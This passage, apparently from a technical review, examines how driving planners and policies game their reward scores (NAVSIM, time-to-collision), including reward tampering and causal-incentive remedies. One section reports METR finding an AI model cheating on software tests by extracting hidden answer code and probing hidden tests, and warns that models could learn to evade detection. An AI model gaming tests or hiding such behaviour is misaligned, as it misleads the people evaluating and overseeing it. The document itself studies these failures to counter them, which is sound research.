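The TTC part could not make up for the omission because it responds only to road users that the car would hit within a second, and none were that close. Driving on the wrong side is dangerous mainly because of vehicles that may appear later.

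A blind spot like this does harm only if training leads planners to behave in ways the score misses. The table compares planners on the standard test scenes before and after training on the NAVSIM score or something close to it. Direction compliance ranges from 0 to 1. Heading jitter, in radians, adds up how abruptly the planned direction changes from one half-second to the next, so a smooth path has a low value.

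| Planner | Overall score | Direction compliance | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive-2B, the smaller of two versions, gained 0.042 points while its direction compliance fell and its jitter more than tripled. The average loss in direction compliance is small, equivalent to about 160 of the 12,000 test scenes going from full marks to zero. Qwen-Drive's loss is too small to distinguish from chance. The DiffusionDrive row compares two released versions that may also differ in other ways.

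NoRD, the counterexample, gained more than any other planner and improved on nearly every quantity that Zhu, Qu and colleagues measured. It started from a much lower score, so it could gain by correcting plain mistakes. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may keep it from producing jagged ones, but nobody has tested this by removing the restriction.

NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091, although it planned slower and shorter paths than before. A plan that collides or leaves the road gets no progress points, and the share of plans that avoided both rose from 82 to 92 per cent. Among those plans, progress hardly changed (0.846 before, 0.847 after), so the increase came almost entirely from fewer plans colliding or leaving the road.

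Searching for a high score has a similar effect to training for one. TOAD keeps a planner's network fixed and, in each scene, searches for a path with a higher predicted score. On a set of difficult scenes, a single round of search raised the actual score of the top candidate by 0.008, while its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD drives a different path, which it selects after applying penalties for discomfort and for straying from the original plan. After ten rounds, this path has a direction compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the top candidate.

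### Rough plans with smooth scores

The jitter in the table rarely lowers the comfort result. Across all test scenes, the planners failed the comfort check in 410 of 291,504 cases, or 0.14 per cent. On the difficult scenes, DiffusionDrive's motion reached only about a third of the comfort limits, so it could become much rougher without losing any points.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues scored the same plans with three graded comfort measures. DiffusionDrive's second version still scored higher than its first on all three, but on the strictest it kept only 65 to 75 per cent of its advantage. A graded comfort measure therefore reveals some of the roughness, but not the part that the tracking controller removes before scoring.

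After training, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². In the simulated motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s², because the controller smoothed away most of the increase. To test how much the score depends on such features, the researchers smoothed DiffusionDrive's paths, which removed 70 to 74 per cent of the heading jitter and changed the mean score by less than 0.01. They also evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans, which nearly halved the largest change of speed and lowered the score by 0.0002.

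Real cars also have controllers, and passengers feel the car's motion rather than the plan, so smoothing by a controller is not a fault in itself. But a team that sees only the score cannot tell whether the planner has learned to drive smoothly or relies on the controller to correct its plans.

### Gains that disappear with a different controller

The difference matters once the car replans. Zhu, Qu and colleagues tested five pairs of planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves, so the planner can make a new plan every half second. The 288 test scenes each lasted four seconds and came from a set in which an earlier planner had failed. Each planner drove every scene twice, once with the usual controller tracking the plan and once in a mode called playback, in which the car followed each plan exactly until the next one replaced it.

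| Planner | Execution | Overall score | Collision part | TTC part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | Controller | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | Playback | 0.688 → 0.452 | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.80 |
| Qwen-Drive | Controller | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | Playback | 0.787 → 0.398 | 0.96 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.74 |
| NoRD | Controller | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
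| NoRD | Playback | 0.516 → 0.672 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Training on the score raised ReCogDrive-2B's result by 0.218 with the controller but lowered it by 0.236 with playback, where the car follows the planned path exactly. The larger ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive also gained with the controller and lost with playback, while NoRD and TOAD gained under both conditions. Most of the planners' losses came from leaving the road and from collisions. After training, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 with playback but fell from 66 to 27 with the controller.

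Qwen-Drive's plans show how this happened. In an earlier playback test, 83 per cent of the trained planner's plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. The car never reached that part of a plan because a new plan replaced it after half a second. The new plan typically set a higher speed than the old one had set for the same moment. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road, although the planner kept planning to slow down.

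In the main test, each new plan raised the intended speed by an average of 2.17 m/s under playback and 0.58 m/s with the controller. The training reward could not penalise this pattern because it scored one complete plan at a time. When the researchers executed the first plan without replacing it, switching from the controller to playback changed the trained planner's score by 0.005. The problem therefore arises from replanning, although the experiment does not show which feature of the plans causes it.

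No real car follows its plan exactly, so playback is not the more realistic of the two. The reversal shows that the improvement depended on using the planner with one particular controller. A team that uses the same planner in a vehicle with a different controller would have to test it again.

Dauner and colleagues warned that a high NAVSIM score does not guarantee good driving when a car keeps replanning. They tested 151 planners on NAVSIM and in the nuPlan simulator, and the NAVSIM score predicted the nuPlan results better than the older measure of how far a plan deviates from the human driver's path. But these planners included simple rule-based ones and networks trained by imitation, and the comparison could not show whether the score would still predict nuPlan results as well for planners trained on it.

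*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the correlation between scores on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which the planner drives continuously in simulation. Zhu, Qu and colleagues cite it among the work that found discrepancies between the two kinds of test. Even when scores correlate across many planners, a single planner can improve on one benchmark and get worse on the other, so the correlation does not replace testing each planner before and after training.

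### What happened to TTC

The faults in direction and smoothness do not concern the TTC part of the score. Zhu, Qu and colleagues matched their wrong-way paths on TTC and applied their graded rescoring only to comfort. Their evidence on TTC itself comes from the results for each part of the score.

In the replanning test, TTC and collisions mostly moved together. Under playback, ReCogDrive-2B's collision part fell by 0.12 and its TTC part by 0.10. Qwen-Drive's fell by 0.21 and 0.22. TTC therefore correctly indicated that the driving had become more dangerous. This agreement is weaker evidence for TTC than it appears, because a car that hits something usually had a TTC below one second just before, so most collisions lower both parts.

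Clear evidence of gaming would be a TTC subscore that held steady or improved while collisions increased. ReCogDrive-8B with the controller comes closest. Its TTC subscore stayed at 0.91 while its collision subscore fell from 0.95 to 0.93, but that drop amounts to about six of 288 scenes and could easily be due to chance.

A second set of results comes from Plan-R1, a planner for nuPlan. Its reward multiplies penalties for collisions and leaving the road by

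(5 TTC + 2 comfort + 2 speed limit + 1 progress) / 10

so TTC has half of the weight. The table gives the results before and after training with this reward.

| Traffic | Overall score | TTC part | Collision part | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 0.855 → 0.889 | 0.901 → 0.902 | 0.956 → 0.953 | 0.942 → 0.984 |
| Reacting | 0.810 → 0.877 | 0.888 → 0.902 | 0.934 → 0.944 | 0.948 → 0.981 |

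None of the changes in TTC or collisions is statistically reliable. The planner improved mainly by staying on the road and making more progress, even though TTC had the largest weight. A large weight evidently does not ensure that training improves the measure it is applied to.

The training method may explain this. Plan-R1 generates four driving sequences for each scene and learns from how their rewards differ from the group's average. If all four pass the TTC test throughout, or all four fail it throughout, the TTC term is the same for each and cancels out. A graded TTC would still distinguish between them, though nobody appears to have tested whether this would help Plan-R1.

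Small changes in the TTC part of the score also call for caution, because retraining alone can change it. Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser three times, changing only the random seed, and got TTC results of 92.8, 93.1 and 94.2. Zhu, Qu and colleagues evaluated one released version of each planner, so their uncertainty estimates cover the choice of scenes but not variation between training runs.

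An easy next step, requiring no new training, would be to record the shortest TTC in every plan as a number and compare its distribution before and after training. If planners had learned to stay just above the threshold, these values would cluster slightly above one second. Also recording the following distance and the braking required at the end of each plan would reveal the tailgating and late braking that the current TTC part does not penalize.

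### The extended score

The second version of NAVSIM corrects several omissions. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists its weights alongside the original ones. Driving direction and traffic lights now multiply the rest of the score, as collisions and the drivable area do. The weighted average becomes

(5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

LK is lane keeping. HC (history comfort) includes the car's motion just before the plan begins, and EC (extended comfort) compares the motion from two successive plans. The new score also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording committed the same fault, such as briefly crossing into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle.

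Some of the earlier gains shrank when Zhu, Qu and colleagues applied the new score to the same plans. ReCogDrive-2B's gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDrive's fell from 0.029 to 0.003, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. NoRD still had a gain of 0.097.

The full test in the second version is harder because it adds 5,462 synthetic scenes to 450 recorded ones. In the synthetic scenes, the car starts from a different position or speed than in the recording, and the planner must make a new plan. ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive no longer showed a reliable gain in the combined score. Their successive plans also became much less consistent in the synthetic scenes, where extended comfort fell from 0.69 to 0.31 for ReCogDrive-2B and from 0.65 to 0.35 for Qwen-Drive. NoRD's combined score rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

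Including a behaviour in the target can also keep that behaviour from getting worse. When TOAD searched for paths using the new score, which includes driving direction, direction compliance rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994 in the recorded scenes. Other differences between the two versions of TOAD may have contributed.

The TTC part is still pass-or-fail with a weight of 5, but the weights now add up to 16 instead of 12, so the new version penalises a short TTC less. A near-collision with full marks on everything else scores 11/16, or 0.69, compared with 0.58 under the original score. A steady 5 m gap at motorway speed still passes, and so does the plan that approaches the queue without braking.

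## Policies that raise the score by changing what other drivers do

In replayed traffic, a policy can change only its own car's path. On a real road, other drivers respond to the car, and the policy can raise its score through their responses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt showed this in 2022 with a simulated highway merge.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

In this simulation, a model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a trained policy controlled a few automated ones. The policy was meant to shorten the average commute, but its reward was the average speed of all vehicles. The two goals seem interchangeable because faster traffic normally arrives sooner.

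Pan and colleagues trained policies with neural networks of different sizes. With smaller networks, the controlled car merged from the ramp onto the highway, but with larger ones it stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway then no longer had to slow down to let it in, and because they outnumbered the stopped car, average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the stopped car never arrived.

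Suppose nine cars are on a 600 m stretch of highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 20 m/s and take 30 s. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine drive at 25 m/s and take 24 s, so the average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 m/s. But if it is still waiting after five minutes, the average commute time has risen from 30 s to at least 51.6 s. Stopping a car lowers the sum of speeds by at most the speed it would have driven, while its commute time can grow without limit.

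A time-to-collision (TTC) term would not have prevented the car from stopping on the ramp. A car standing on an empty ramp has an infinite TTC, and any driver who comes up behind it has to brake.

Pan and colleagues varied four kinds of capability: network size, training time, how finely the policy could choose its actions, and how much noise there was in its observations. Across four environments, they found five cases in which more capable policies earned more proxy reward but did worse on the target. In four of these, policies behaved as intended until capability passed a certain threshold, where their behavior abruptly became qualitatively different.

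An abrupt change in behaviour is plausible at a merge. A car that merges slowly holds up the highway more, and scores worse, than one that merges briskly or stays on the ramp, so training is unlikely to pass gradually between the last two behaviours. A developer who tests only small policies would then have no warning of the change. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed detecting unusual policies directly, and offered several simple detectors as a starting point.

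*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same traffic task to explain why average speed had looked like a good reward. When a common model of human driving controlled the automated cars, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes. After a policy was trained on speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the human driving model, which served as the base policy. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the target under the base policy, but optimising the proxy makes the target worse than it was under that policy.

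Their remedy is to penalise the trained policy for departing from the base policy. The penalty works better when it compares the situations the two policies reach, and not just their actions. A car that brakes slightly more than usual at each step differs little in its actions, but ends up stationary on a ramp where the base policy would almost never stop. In all the environments they tested, penalising differences in situations led to better results on the target than penalising differences in actions.

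### Capability and gaming since 2022

The 2022 experiments suggest that more capable policies game their reward more, but more recent evidence is mixed. Among the planners trained on the NAVSIM score, NoRD gained the most and also improved its driving direction and smoothness.

The largest systems now game tests in ways that affect how capable they appear. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer or by using intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

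METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software, but it did not have the longest time horizon under strict scoring. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* compares it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. The uncertainty is too large to rank the two models, especially as only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Still, the comparison does not support a rule that the most capable model cheats most. METR also believes that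 prompts and the exact wording of tasks influence the cheating rate.

Capability evidently makes some forms of gaming possible, while training and instructions affect whether a system uses them. METR says a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. So a developer who detects no gaming in a stronger policy still can't conclude that it is safe.

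### A merge that keeps time-to-collision high

The same mechanism can defeat a TTC reward. Suppose a policy drives at 20 m/s on a slip road. In the lane it is merging into, one car is well ahead and another is approaching from behind, both at 30 m/s. The policy moves in 20 m in front of the approaching car and stays at 20 m/s. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

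| Time after the merge | Gap behind | Closing speed | Follower's TTC | Policy's own TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s | infinite |
| 1.0 s | 10 m | 10 m/s | 1.0 s | infinite |
| 1.5 s | 5.8 m | 7 m/s | 0.8 s | infinite |
| 2.0 s | 3.0 m | 4 m/s | 0.75 s | infinite |
| 2.7 s | 1.7 m | 0 m/s | infinite | infinite |

The car-following rewards described earlier use only the TTC to the vehicle ahead. In this merge, that vehicle is pulling away, so the policy receives no penalty. Waiting for the other car to pass would have taken longer without improving the policy's TTC. A reward that combines TTC with progress therefore favours the assertive merge.

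Including the TTC of the car behind helps, but the penalty lasts less than three seconds. It ends because the other driver brakes, leaving the two cars 1.7 m apart. If that driver takes longer than about 1.17 s to react, braking at 6 m/s² no longer prevents a collision. A driver who does not react at all hits the merging car after two seconds, at a relative speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h).

### Planning around other drivers' reactions

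Some researchers have deliberately built planners that use other drivers' reactions. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that planners which treat people as moving obstacles become defensive and hard for others to understand. Their planner predicts how a driver will respond to each manoeuvre it considers and takes that response into account when comparing manoeuvres.

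The method starts with a model of the human driver as someone who approximately maximises a reward of their own. This reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the lane. The researchers estimate the weights from people's driving in a simulator, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. If R_H is the human's reward and R_A the automated car's, the planner solves two nested problems:

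human response to plan a: h(a) = the action h that maximises R_H(a, h)

chosen plan: the a that maximises R_A(a, h(a))

A planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle uses one fixed prediction instead of h(a). Sadigh and colleagues show that, in a lane change, such a planner merges behind the human driver, whereas one that anticipates the driver braking merges in front.

The car merged ahead of human drivers to slow them down and blocked two lanes to move them into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, which encouraged the other driver to go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres by hand. The intersection manoeuvre benefited the other driver, so influencing others is not in itself a sign of gaming.

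A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), presents this influence as a way to make traffic safer and more efficient, and reports that user studies suggest the cars can change lanes and coordinate at intersections safely. The planner does not merge in front of a human driver it senses is distracted, a safeguard that the merge in the table lacks. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car tests whether the driver is distracted, for example by inching forward at an intersection and observing the response.

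Other planners influence drivers by braking. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car tests whether the driver behind wants to go faster than a cut-off such as 23 m/s. If so, it slows down beside a gap in the next lane until that driver changes lanes. Slowing down can only lengthen the car's own TTC to the vehicle ahead, but it shortens the TTC of the driver behind.

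The effects can also spread beyond the driver the planner models. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) notes that optimising the automated car's reward can implicitly manipulate the human-driven car. To keep the calculation manageable, each automated car models its influence on one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. If that driver brakes hard, the driver behind may have to brake harder, but the calculation omits this.

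### Replayed and reacting traffic

Log replay, which NAVSIM uses, hides this influence completely. If the follower in the example kept 30 m/s in the recording, it will hit the merging car in the replay, although a real driver would probably have braked. If the scorer counts the crash, the policy learns to avoid the merge, but if it excuses collisions from behind, the policy can merge without a penalty for the crash. Either way, the test can't show whether the manoeuvre depends on another driver braking.

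In replay, the policy can also get credit for a reaction it did not cause, for example if the recorded follower slowed down to let a human driver in.

Reactive simulation replaces the recording with a model of how drivers respond. It can show when a merge makes other drivers brake, but the results depend on the model. If every simulated driver reacts after exactly one second and brakes at 6 m/s², the merge in the table never causes a crash, and a policy trained with that model would learn that cutting in is safe. If one driver in twenty takes longer than 1.17 s to react, one merge in twenty ends in a collision.

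In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) warn that when a planner assumes known models of other drivers, overconfidence in those models can make it aggressive and potentially dangerous. They therefore gave each simulated car a randomly chosen level of cooperativeness that the others could not see. The policy trained for 20,000 episodes among cars that followed fixed priority rules and never yielded to merging traffic, then for another 50,000 among eight learning cars with different levels of cooperativeness. When two cars collided, the one without the right of way received the larger penalty.

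Variety among the other drivers makes it harder for a policy to rely on one predictable reaction. But the other cars are still controlled by trained policies that are penalized for crashing, and they are never distracted. A stricter test would add drivers who react late or not at all, and report the crash rate separately for each group of drivers. If the crash rate rises much more with these drivers for an assertive policy than for a cautious one, the assertive policy's good results depend on other drivers paying attention.

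### The incentive to control another driver

Researchers can also look for this dependence before training, by drawing a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the policy's decision, the reward and the other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. For the assertive merge, it contains two routes from the decision to the reward:

merge → own position and speed → reward

merge → follower's braking → no collision → reward

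*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses such diagrams to identify instrumental control incentives. A policy has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can gain reward by influencing that variable. The test is whether the best achievable return would change if the variable behaved as it would have after a different action. If the policy merged but the follower drove on as though it had stayed on the slip road, they would crash. This would change the return, so the policy has an incentive to control the follower's braking.

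A simpler check is to follow the arrows in the diagram. A control incentive over a variable is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. Whether the incentive exists in a particular case depends on the numbers. For example, if the follower were 200 m back, its braking would make no difference.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links these incentives to intention by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. This gives a precise way to distinguish braking that the policy causes in order to raise its reward from braking that is a side effect, without making claims about the network's internals.

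### Rewarding some routes and not others

A path-specific objective counts only the reward that a policy gains through acceptable causal paths. The designer chooses the variable that the policy should not use to raise its score, here the follower's motion. A simulator then calculates how the follower would move if the policy took a default action, such as staying on the slip road, and the scorer evaluates the policy's actual manoeuvre as if the follower had moved that way.

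In the example, the follower therefore stays at 30 m/s whatever the policy does, so the policy can no longer raise its score by making the other driver brake. Even if the policy accelerates from 20 to 30 m/s at 2 m/s², the follower gains 25 m on it before their speeds match. A merge 20 m ahead of the follower now scores as a collision, while one 40 m ahead does not.

Log replay has a similar effect by accident, because the recorded drivers don't react to the policy. This removes the policy's incentive to influence other drivers during training, but it also hides any such influence during testing. A developer could therefore train with a path-specific objective and test in traffic that reacts to the policy.

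Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, but the agent can push them into a river. The short path earns 10 points and the long path earns 1. A standard agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. With the path-specific objective, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. A merging policy could likewise use a gap that another driver had opened unprompted.

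A system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. In a second experiment, users' preferences drifted less when a simulated recommendation system had no incentive to change them. But they still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because users came to like whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method makes a system safe only if unintended influence rarely does harm. Traffic does not clearly meet that condition, since a clumsy merge can startle a driver whether or not the policy gains from it.

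To use the method, the designer must also know what the follower would have done. Experiments generally cannot establish this beyond a single time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions about how drivers behave. The method therefore depends on the same driver model that caused difficulties in reactive simulation.

### Which influence is proper

Merging also shows why the designer can't simply prevent the policy from influencing other drivers at all. In a queue where the gaps are shorter than a car, nobody can merge unless someone makes room. Hu and colleagues point out that an automated car that ignores other drivers' cooperativeness may never get into dense traffic. Under an objective that holds everyone else's motion fixed, the car would wait at the end of the slip road indefinitely, much like the car in the 2022 experiment.

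One compromise is to allow influence but charge for the inconvenience. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add this term to the automated car's costs:

courtesy cost = max(0, human's cost − human's cost in the alternative)

The human driver's cost function covers safety, speed, comfort and progress. In simulated lane changes, a car without the courtesy term cut in closely and made the human brake. As the term's weight increased, the car left a larger gap, and it merged behind the human when the human was driving faster. The term also brought the model's trajectories closer to those of real drivers in the NGSIM recordings, which suggests that people already drive with some courtesy.

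The inconvenience attributed to the automated car depends on the alternative used for comparison. Sun and colleagues tried three: the automated car is absent, it does whatever helps the human most, or it keeps doing what it was doing. All three gave the same result for a simple lane change, but the results differed when a human wanted to turn right into the path of an automated car going straight. If the alternative is an absent or helpful car, the human could have turned at once, so the automated car yields. If the alternative is a car that holds its speed, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the automated car goes first because doing so adds no inconvenience.

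Choosing the default action in a path-specific objective also requires deciding what other drivers were entitled to expect. This can't be calculated, so the designer has to take it from traffic law, local custom or an explicit judgement. TTC doesn't provide this information, because it has the same value whether or not the driver who braked had the right of way.

### Acting on the measuring device

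In the extreme case, the policy raises its reward by altering the measurement itself, which researchers call reward tampering. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their framework, in which the variable to protect is whatever produces the reward.

Suppose the merging car measures the TTC of the car behind with a rear-facing radar that covers a limited angle. If the policy turns the car slightly as it merges, the radar can no longer detect the car behind. The software then has no vehicle to track and reports an infinite TTC, although the true value is still 2 s. The danger remains, whereas in the assertive merge it passes because the other driver brakes.

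In a simulator, the designer can prevent this by calculating TTC from the true positions of all vehicles. The problem returns if the policy continues to learn on real roads, where the reward is calculated from sensor readings. Farquhar and colleagues describe several remedies as versions of the same idea. One evaluates future situations with a frozen copy of the current reward function, so the policy gains nothing by altering the function. Another, decoupled approval, uses feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes, so that the action taken cannot corrupt its own evaluation.

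Protecting the measuring device from the policy's influence is easier to justify than protecting other drivers' motion, because a policy rarely has a good reason to influence the device. An exception is a car that slows down so that its camera can see past a parked van. This changes the reading, but the designer should want the car to do it.

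## Adaptive cruise control and measures that include the power to brake

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the speed its driver has set and slows it when the sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead. The controller must never let the car hit that vehicle. Because brakes have limits, a rule that keeps TTC long cannot guarantee this, so engineers have developed measures that also account for how hard each car can brake.

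### What a limit on TTC guarantees

Suppose a controller keeps TTC at or above a value T at every moment. If g is the gap and w the closing speed, then w is never more than g/T. The closing speed is the rate at which the gap shrinks, so

dg/dt ≥ −g/T, and therefore g(t) ≥ g₀ e^(−t/T)

where g₀ is the starting gap. With T at 4 s and a starting gap of 40 m, at least 14.7 m remains after 4 s and 5.4 m after 8 s. The gap can become very small, but it never reaches zero, so the cars cannot collide.

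The difficulty is keeping TTC there. When TTC is exactly T, the follower can stay on the limit only by braking at

leader's deceleration + w/T

If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the follower cannot do this at any closing speed. If the two cars are again 5 m apart at 30 m/s and both brake fully at the same instant, TTC falls from infinity to 4 s in about 0.6 s, and the cars collide 2.2 s after braking begins, at a relative speed of 4.5 m/s.

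In other situations the limit is stricter than necessary. A car at 30 m/s, 120 m from a stationary lorry, has a TTC of 4 s. The car would have to brake at 7.5 m/s² to keep its TTC at 4 s, but it can stop in time by braking at 3.75 m/s².

### Acceleration and required braking

One repair is to replace the assumption of constant speed with constant acceleration. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, list this measure, modified TTC, among many alternatives. If a is the follower's acceleration minus the leader's, the time t to a collision satisfies

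g = w t + a t²/2, so t = (√(w² + 2ag) − w) / a

If the number under the root is negative, the follower is braking hard enough to avoid a collision. For the cars 5 m apart, modified TTC drops from infinity to 1.3 s as soon as the leader brakes at 6 m/s². Until then it is infinite, like TTC, so modified TTC warns earlier than TTC in an emergency but does not detect tailgating.

Modified TTC also gives a policy a new way to influence the measure, because the formula includes the acceleration the policy chooses. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s needs to brake at 0.625 m/s² to avoid contact. If it brakes at 0.7 m/s² on every second step and coasts in between, modified TTC is at first infinite on the braking steps, although the average braking is too weak to prevent a collision.

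Another measure, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, is the required deceleration from the braking studies, with the closing speed in place of the car's own speed:

required deceleration = w² / (2g)

Unlike TTC, required deceleration distinguishes a gentle stop from an emergency stop when both have the same time left. Li and colleagues describe an extension, the crash potential index, that estimates how likely the required deceleration is to exceed what the brakes can deliver. But both measures assume that the leader keeps its speed, so when the two vehicles travel at equal speeds, the required deceleration is zero at any distance.

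Road geometry causes further errors. In Li and colleagues' simulations, one-dimensional measures differed from three-dimensional ones by as much as 300 per cent for TTC values above 1.5 s, and by about 20 per cent below that. For crossing paths, *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (Eggert and Puphal, 2023) uses the time until two vehicles are closest and their distance at that moment. If two cars approach a crossing at 10 m/s, one from 20 m away and the other from 30 m, TTC is undefined because they miss each other, but their centres pass within about 7 m of each other after 2.5 s.

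### The distance that TCAS adds to tau

Aviation engineers had to deal with slow closure when designing the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Its alerts use tau, the range divided by the closing speed. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart on nearly the same heading, closing at 10 knots, have a tau of three minutes. But if either turned, they could collide in well under a minute, so an alert based on tau alone would come too late.

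The designers therefore added a distance D to the calculation:

modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)

At long range this nearly equals tau, but it falls to zero at a range of D instead of at contact. Any range of D or less meets the range condition for an alert, however slowly the aircraft are closing. A separate condition covers altitude.

This modification would reveal the slow approach in which a follower holds TTC constant, if it were applied to cars with D set to 15 m. At a gap of 16 m and a closing speed of 0.5 m/s, TTC is 32 s, while the modified value is 3.9 s. However, a fixed distance suits only some speeds. Fifteen metres is ample in a slow queue, but a car at 30 m/s covers it in half a second.

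### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a minimum distance that depends on speed, reaction time and braking. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The follower must leave enough room to stop even if the leader suddenly brakes hard and the follower accelerates until it reacts:

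d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the follower's speed, u the leader's speed, ρ the reaction time and a the follower's greatest acceleration during that time. The follower then brakes at b or harder, and B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the leader. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the reaction time is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The follower covers 31 m before it reacts and another 85.3 m while braking from 32 m/s. The leader stops after 56.3 m. The follower therefore needs a gap of 60.1 m, although TTC is infinite at any gap. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

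| Assumption changed | Minimum distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 60 m |
| Reaction time of 0.1 s | 23 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| Wet road that halves both cars' braking | 89 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 116 m |

RSS also specifies what a car must do when the gap is too short. During the reaction time, it may accelerate at up to *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe.

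Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower which obeys these rules never hits its leader. Before any collision, the gap must first become too short. At that moment the follower still has exactly the minimum distance, which is enough to stop even in the worst case. It therefore either regains a safe distance or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. The proof assumes that the leader never brakes harder than B and never reverses.

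*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the model in a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, and proves that no collisions occur in the direction of travel. It also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and uses monitors to measure whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes.

RSS also has rules about the cars around a policy, such as "Do not cut in recklessly." In the merge described earlier, the car behind had a gap of 20 m, but it would need 91 m with the values above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still reject the stricter rule that a lane change must not disturb anyone else's motion, because a car that obeyed it would block traffic.

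### A barrier function for cruise control

RSS sets a minimum distance and a response for when the gap falls below it. A control barrier function instead limits how fast a car may approach the edge of the safe region. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used adaptive cruise control as one of their main examples. Their safety requirement was a time gap of at least 1.8 s, which corresponds to the rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. It can be written with a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary:

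h = g − 1.8v

One of the two forms of barrier that they analyse then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. By the same argument as for TTC, h never falls below h₀ e^(−αt). In fact, keeping TTC at or above T is this condition with the gap itself as h and α equal to 1/T.

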